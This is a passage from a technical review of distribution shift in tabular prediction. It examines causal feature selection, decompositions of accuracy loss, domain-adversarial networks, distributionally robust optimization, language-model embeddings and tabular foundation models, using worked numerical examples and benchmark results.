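| Explanation | Relationship between the outcome and the chosen causes | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The data lack some parents | Changes | Adding the missing parents makes it stable |
| Some features have the wrong label | Changes | A different set of measured features makes it stable |
| The mechanism differs by place | Changes | It still changes with every parent included |
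| The shifts are mild | Stable | Causal models do better once other relationships change enough |

More than one explanation can be true of the same task.

#### Missing parents

Nastl and Hardt labeled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. For income, only four of 23 features met that standard: age, sex, race and place of birth. They put education, occupation and hours worked in the arguably causal set. Education clearly affects income, so the smaller set lacks at least one important parent, and the theory doesn't predict that such a set will be stable. The poor results for the smallest sets are therefore a weak test of the theory.

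The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they are meant to cover all the parents in the data. Their drops in accuracy were indistinguishable from those of the full sets in 15 of 16 tasks. The arguably causal sets can still omit unmeasured parents, and non-causal features may then help by acting as proxies for those parents. For example, Nastl and Hardt suggest that the survey year and the state carry information about economic conditions. This fits Reddy and colleagues' account of hidden confounding, although a feature can also improve predictions without being a proxy for a missing cause.

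#### Mislabeled features

To see whether mistakes in labeling features as causal could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt removed each causal feature in turn and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal sets. For 14 tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets of features. Almost none of the resulting models did better in new domains than the model with all features.

The one exception was predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Some subsets did better on this task, and all of them left out the skill the question tests. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't favor causal predictors either.

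These checks make it unlikely that one wrong label explains the accuracy ranking. They are less informative about several wrong labels at once, since they cover only 500 of the roughly 8 million possible subsets for income. They also compare accuracy, and a correct set of parents could have a perfectly stable relationship to the outcome but predict it less accurately than the full set of features.

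Algorithms that infer causes from data don't offer an easy way to correct the causal labels. One widely used method, the PC algorithm, listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes and weeks worked as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt consider both to be effects.

#### Mechanisms that differ by place

Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. Smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. If effects vary this way, the relationship between the parents and the outcome will change across places, even if the set of parents is complete and correctly labeled.

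Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method that tests which sets of features have a stable relationship to the outcome across several source domains, then returns the features that all the accepted sets share. Nastl and Hardt were able to apply it to six tasks, and it returned causal parents in only one.

However, ICP can return an empty result either because no set passes the test or because so many pass that they have no feature in common. If no set passes, the mechanism may vary or a hidden variable may be interfering. Too many sets may pass if the source domains are very similar. A linear version of the test can also reject the true parents because their effect is nonlinear. The ICP results are therefore consistent with changing mechanisms, but these other problems could also explain them.

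ICP can also return a true cause that is not enough for stable prediction. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, suppose two source populations differ only in the distribution of one cause. Every set containing that cause passes, so ICP returns only that cause. If the other cause then shifts in the target, a model based on ICP's result can have an arbitrarily large loss.

#### Shifts too mild for the guarantee to matter

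The skin cancer example also shows how a causal predictor can lose when all the conditions hold. Kostin and colleagues make Y the sum of its two causes plus noise. Each symptom equals Y plus its own noise, and all the noise terms have variance 1. In the target, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t. Models trained on unlimited source data then have these expected squared errors:

| Features | Expected squared error on the target |
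|---|---|
| The two causes | 1 |
| The two causes and the unshifted symptom | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The symptoms help estimate the noise in Y, which the causes leave unexplained. The full model gives each symptom a weight of one third, so a shift of t in one symptom moves the prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error. The full model does better than the causes plus the unshifted symptom until t reaches about 1.2, and better than the causes alone until t reaches about 2.4, more than twice the standard deviation of the noise.

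The disease example has a similar threshold. The model that uses both exposure and symptom remains more accurate than the model that uses exposure alone as long as more than 80% of sick people have the symptom. A fall from 90% to 85% would cause a conditional shift, but the full model would still be more accurate.

Nastl and Hardt saw the same pattern in simulations. They generated data from a known causal graph and varied the strength and location of the shift. The full model was the most accurate unless the shift was strong and confined to the effects of the outcome, when the causal model was more accurate.

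A causal model's accuracy can drop even when P(Y | parents) is stable, because the mix of cases can change. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the full model had a significantly smaller drop than the model limited to causal features, but this doesn't by itself show that P(Y | parents) changed. The causal models essentially predicted the majority outcome in 7 tasks, so their accuracy there depended mostly on how common that outcome was. In the poverty task, for example, the accuracy of a constant prediction changes by 21.6 percentage points between the two populations. A change in the distribution of the causes could produce such a difference without any change in P(Y | parents). Decomposing the causal model's own drop would help to separate the effects of these two changes.

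### Where the conditions are credible

None of these results refutes the invariance theory, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. If the theory's conditions hold, it follows mathematically that P(Y | parents) is the same in every domain. But Nastl and Hardt argue that the conditions are unlikely to hold in the kinds of tabular data they studied, and that supporters of causal methods now need to provide real benchmark datasets on which those methods succeed.

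That is a reasonable demand for social data, because few people would claim that a census records every cause of income, and eligibility rules for public benefits differ between states. Machlanski and colleagues, who defend a role for causality, also accept that datasets rarely include all the causes of an outcome. However, poor accuracy does not prove that the conditions fail, because the skin cancer example has poor accuracy and satisfies all of them.

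The conditions are easier to defend when researchers know how a system works and what has changed. Kostin and colleagues used data from a light tunnel, a physical apparatus with sensors and known parts that experimenters can intervene on, and could work with sets of features that were stable across three source domains. In their data on gene expression in human cells, where many influences are unobserved, ICP accepted no set. Experiments with known interventions are therefore not enough if important causes remain hidden.

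Nastl and Hardt mention two medical tasks where other research suggests that causal methods may help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. In the second task, teams know about the change in record-keeping in advance, so they can ask which features it is likely to affect.

A predictor that is stable across the source domains may not be stable in the target domain, and Kostin and colleagues stress that no amount of source data can establish that it is. To establish this, a team needs either outcomes from the target or outside knowledge of the causal graph and of which mechanisms have changed.

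## What the decomposition says about repairing a model

Before any data from a new population arrive, a team can prepare by choosing features for their causal role. With labeled cases from the target, it can find out what changed and choose a repair to match. Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the source data when the source-to-shared term is large, collecting the missing kinds of cases when the shared-to-target term is large, and collecting new outcomes or new features when the conditional term is large. Only a few experiments test whether this advice produces better models.

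### Two age shifts and two repairs

Cai and colleagues constructed two shifts in age for a model that predicts employment. In the first, the training data contain only people aged 25 or under. In the second, the training data include people of all ages but too many young ones. They tested both models on the general population, with these results (the terms are in percentage points of accuracy lost):

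| | Only young people | Too many young people |
|---|---|---|
| Source-to-shared term | 0.23 | 2.03 |
| Conditional term | −0.01 | 0.27 |
| Shared-to-target term | 17.21 | 5.15 |
| Repair | Sample people of all ages | Reweight the existing data |
| Target accuracy before the repair | 66% | 69% |
| Target accuracy after the repair | 73% | 80% |

The conditional term is close to zero in both columns, so neither model needed a new feature. In the first experiment, almost all of the drop is in the shared-to-target term. The domain classifier distinguished the two populations mostly by age, which indicated whom to sample. In the second experiment, the source-to-shared term is larger than in the first, and Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that reweighting might be enough.

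However, the terms alone don't make that choice clear. In the second experiment, the shared-to-target term is still two and a half times the source-to-shared term, so an analyst who acted on the largest term would have paid for new data. It is more useful to know whether the source contains any older people, because reweighting counts each of them several times and can't work if there are none. An analyst can check this in the age column, without a decomposition.

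Cai and colleagues don't report how much new data would have helped in the second experiment. The accuracies of 73% and 80% don't show which repair is better, because they may be for different targets. Namkoong's slides on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describe the second target as an "evenly sampled population".

Reweighting helps only if the original model fits some groups badly in order to fit others well. Suppose that 20% of young people and 80% of older people have jobs, and that young people make up 80% of the source and 30% of the target. A model too simple to distinguish the groups must make one prediction for everyone. On the source, its best choice is that nobody has a job, which is wrong for 62% of the target:

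0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

After reweighting, the model does best by predicting that everyone has a job, and its error rate falls to 38%. A model that can distinguish the groups has an error rate of 20% with or without the weights. The 11-point gain therefore suggests that the original employment model fitted older people poorly, as one would expect if its training data included few of them.

### Why similar representations did not help

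The satellite-image experiment tested a repair designed for covariate shift. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns a representation of each image that two classifiers use. One is trained on labeled source images to predict land use. The other is trained to distinguish source images from target images, which requires no target labels. Training adjusts the representation to make the first classifier accurate and the second inaccurate.

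As described earlier, this moved most of the loss from the covariate terms to the conditional term without improving accuracy on the target. The standard errors are at most 0.4 points, so sampling noise can't explain the move between terms.

Suppose, for example, that half of the source images show forest and half show cropland, and the representation has one value for each. In the target, 80% of the images show forest. The representation still identifies every image correctly, but a domain classifier can partly tell the populations apart because the forest value is more common in the target. To make the two distributions match, the network has to give the cropland value to 30% of the target images even though they show forest. This removes the covariate shift in the representation, but 60% of the target images with the cropland value now show forest (0.3/0.5), compared with none in the source.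 The error rate on the target rises from 0 to 30%, and training can't correct this because the target images have no labels.

Zeng and colleagues cite a classical bound on target error that shows the tradeoff. Apart from sampling error, the bound has two parts. The first measures how much the source and target feature distributions differ in ways the models under consideration can detect. The second is the lowest combined error any single model can have on the source and the target. In the example, matching the representations reduces the first part to zero and raises the second from 0 to 0.3.

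In the real data, the mix of geographical regions differs between the two periods, so there was little reason to expect a good representation to have the same distribution in both. Cai and colleagues present the experiment as an explanation of why DANN fails, and the explanation is convincing. The experiment also shows a limit of the diagnosis, since an analyst could have diagnosed the shift correctly, chosen a matching remedy and gained nothing. The standard network's drop consisted almost entirely of covariate terms, and Cai and colleagues recommend domain adaptation methods such as DANN for that situation.

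### Robust training under conditional shift

When an analyst expects the relationship between features and outcome to change but doesn't know how, one option is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the source. DRO chooses an ambiguity set U, which contains all distributions within some distance of the source, and minimizes the worst average loss over that set:

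minimize over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The analyst has to choose how to measure distance and how far the set extends, which is its radius.

In the August 2025 revision of WhyShift, Liu and colleagues found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. They also found that the model class, such as boosted trees or a neural network, and the choice of settings affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did. Namkoong, a coauthor, says this result comes from an analysis of 10,000 distributionally robust optimization (DRO) models. The ambiguity set's effect was inconsistent across outcomes. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what DRO is meant to improve.

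One reason is that the worst distribution in the set may be very different from the real target. Suppose that 70% of people with certain features have the outcome, and a model must predict the probability of the outcome for them. Its loss is the squared difference between that probability and the result. Ordinary training gives 0.7. If the ambiguity set allows the true rate to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, robust training gives 0.5, because the expected loss is then 0.25 whatever the true rate is.

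| True rate in the target | Expected loss at 0.7 | Expected loss at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The robust answer is better only if the rate falls below 0.6. If the rate stays the same or rises, protecting against a fall has made the model less accurate.

Namkoong reports a similar pattern in census data. Training boosted trees on the worst-case distribution from one DRO method improved accuracy in the worst of 50 target states on the public insurance task, but considerably reduced overall accuracy on the targets.

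The 2023 version of WhyShift compared robust methods with others less evenly, because it used neural networks for DRO but boosted trees for several competing methods. Some of the differences therefore came from the model class. The robust methods were competitive in three of the seven selected pairs, including two with strong conditional shift, and did worse in the others. For income models moving from California to Puerto Rico, the robust methods did much better when Liu and colleagues used labeled target cases to choose the settings. Boosted trees also improved, so the labels may be more valuable than the robust objective.

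Other benchmarks give similar results, though none of them isolates conditional shift. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) summarizes several. In Gardner and colleagues' TableShift, robustness methods sometimes slightly narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy, but whenever they did, source accuracy fell. In Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over time, none of 13 methods consistently beat standard training.

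*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* argues that analysts using DRO should build the ambiguity set around the covariate and conditional shifts they expect in the task at hand, rather than guard against every shift within a given distance. A decomposition could show which shifts to expect. Namkoong describes an attempt at this for public insurance models moving from Nebraska to Louisiana, where the relationship between income and insurance had changed most. The researchers restricted the ambiguity set to shifts in selected variables, and performance varied greatly with the selection. An analyst without target outcomes would have difficulty choosing these variables.

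### Language-model embeddings and a few target labels

Zeng and colleagues assumed that no method can anticipate an arbitrary conditional shift, and looked for models that a few labeled target cases could correct. They wrote each row of a table as text, with phrases such as "The [feature name] is [value]", and added a description of the task. A language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, converted the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 people from the source state, and trained it further on 32 people from the target state. They did not change the language model.

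A table may record occupation as an arbitrary code, whereas an embedding can reflect what the occupation is. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that this background knowledge makes it easier for one model to fit both populations, which would reduce the second part of the bound above.

They compared 22 algorithms in 261,000 configurations across the 7,650 pairs of states. To avoid counting trivial differences, they considered only the pairs in which the best method beat the next best by more than one point of F1-score. The network with embeddings was the best method in these shares of those pairs:

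| Task | Source training only | With 32 more target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

In the 500 pairs per task with the most conditional shift, the embeddings alone raised the neural network's F1-score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for change of address, but lowered it for public insurance. Further training on 32 target cases then raised the public insurance score to 2.2 points above XGBoost's.

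Zeng and colleagues used 32 labeled target cases to choose the settings of every method, so even "source training only" relied on some target labels. The networks with further training used 64 in total. To see whether the extra labels alone explained the gain, the researchers compared using all 64 cases to choose settings with using half for settings and half for further training. Further training was clearly better for change of address and public insurance, but only marginally better for income. The technique for updating the network made little difference, except that one did several points worse on public insurance.

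This is the broadest evidence that a repair aimed at conditional shift can work with few resources. But all the pairs come from American census data, and the language model was presumably trained on a lot of text about American occupations and states. The repair might help less with a hospital's laboratory codes or a factory's sensor readings.

### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, much of the research on tabular data has turned to foundation models, such as the TabPFN and TabICL families. These models learn from a very large number of datasets, often synthetic, then take a new training set as input and make predictions without further training. The training and test cases they learn from follow the same distribution, so there is no particular reason to expect them to handle conditional shift.

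In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks. AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on the target than on the source, and models that did better on the source tended to do better on the target. They conclude that the models have no inherent robustness. Their comparison of kinds of pretraining data is less reliable because they group TabFM with the models pretrained on real data but describe its training data as synthetic. They also didn't divide the drops in AUC into covariate and conditional terms.

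Helli and colleagues tried to make TabPFN resistant to shift by changing its pretraining. They generated synthetic datasets from causal models whose relationships drift over time, so that their version could learn to recognize a trend and extend it. This covers conditional shift as long as the change is gradual and the data record when each case occurred. On 18 datasets, eight of them synthetic, its accuracy on later periods was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative.

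The advantage did not carry over to other kinds of shift. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the same model to their 14 datasets, it averaged 1.4 points worse on the shifted data than the standard version, and every harmful shift remained harmful. The model was tested outside the conditions it was built for, since their datasets mostly involve covariate shift or a change of domain, and some consist of images. A team would need to know that its shift is a gradual drift before choosing this repair, and it can't learn that from a decomposition of a single source and target.

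*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) combines TabPFN with robust training. Its results for three states show how uneven the gains can be. The table lists the change in the score of the worst-served group, in points:

| Source state | Same state | Another state |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | +10.5 | +8.1 (Massachusetts) |
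| Michigan | +8.4 | +9.8 (Arizona) |
| Massachusetts | −6.1 | −5.4 (Michigan) |

The method either helped in both the training state and the new state or hurt in both. This pattern is weak because it comes from only three states, but it suggests that much of the gain comes from fitting neglected groups better rather than from protecting against changes between states.

The closest thing to a test under conditional shift is an older comparison by Zeng and colleagues, in which the first TabPFN did significantly worse than the embeddings with further training. But that version could take in only 1,024 of the 20,000 source cases, a restriction that newer versions have relaxed.

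### What the diagnosis adds

A small term doesn't show that the matching remedy is useless. In the first age experiment the conditional term was zero, yet the successful repair was to collect new labeled cases, which is also a standard remedy for conditional shift. The terms measure how much the current model's loss changed, while the value of a repair depends on how much better another model could do. Suppose a model errs on 30% of young people and 30% of older people. A change in the share of older people from 20% to 70% then produces no drop and no covariate term. But if reweighting would lead to a model that errs on 40% of young people and 10% of older people, the target error rate would fall from 30% to 19%:

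0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

On the source, that model would have an error rate of 34%, so ordinary training had no reason to choose it.

Some evidence suggests that target labels help most where the conditional term is largest. In Zeng and colleagues' study, for public insurance, the gain from further training was almost five times as large in the 100 pairs with the most conditional shift as in all pairs, and for income it was about nine times as large. However, they ranked pairs by the points lost to conditional shift, and a pair that loses many points this way usually has a large total drop too. Ranking by the total drop, which needs no domain classifier, might have selected mostly the same pairs.

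A decomposition also uses up labeled target cases. With 32 of them and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 7 points, which is too large to divide a 10-point drop between two causes. A team with several thousand labeled target cases can estimate the terms well, but it can also simply train on those cases. The decomposition is most likely to be useful when the number of labeled cases falls between these extremes, or when the repair is expensive, such as adding a question to a survey.

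Most of the successful repairs come from the people who designed the diagnostic methods, and in several cases they had created the shift themselves. Cai and colleagues chose the age ranges and removed education from the data, so they knew which repair should work. Liu and colleagues repaired an income model under a natural shift by adding English proficiency, but this worked in only one of the two places they tried.

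Liu and colleagues compared a repair guided by a diagnosis with an unguided one. Labels from the region they had identified helped more than the same number of labels from randomly chosen examples, although finding the region also required labels. Singh and colleagues report that the targeted repairs suggested by their diagnosis reduced the decline in performance.

A stronger test would compare two procedures on many pairs of populations that the researchers had not altered, with the same number of target labels for each procedure. The first would use some of its labels to decompose the shift and choose a repair based on the result. The second would apply a fixed default, such as retraining on the source and target data together. A default repair is a better baseline than an unrepaired model, which a guided repair can easily beat.
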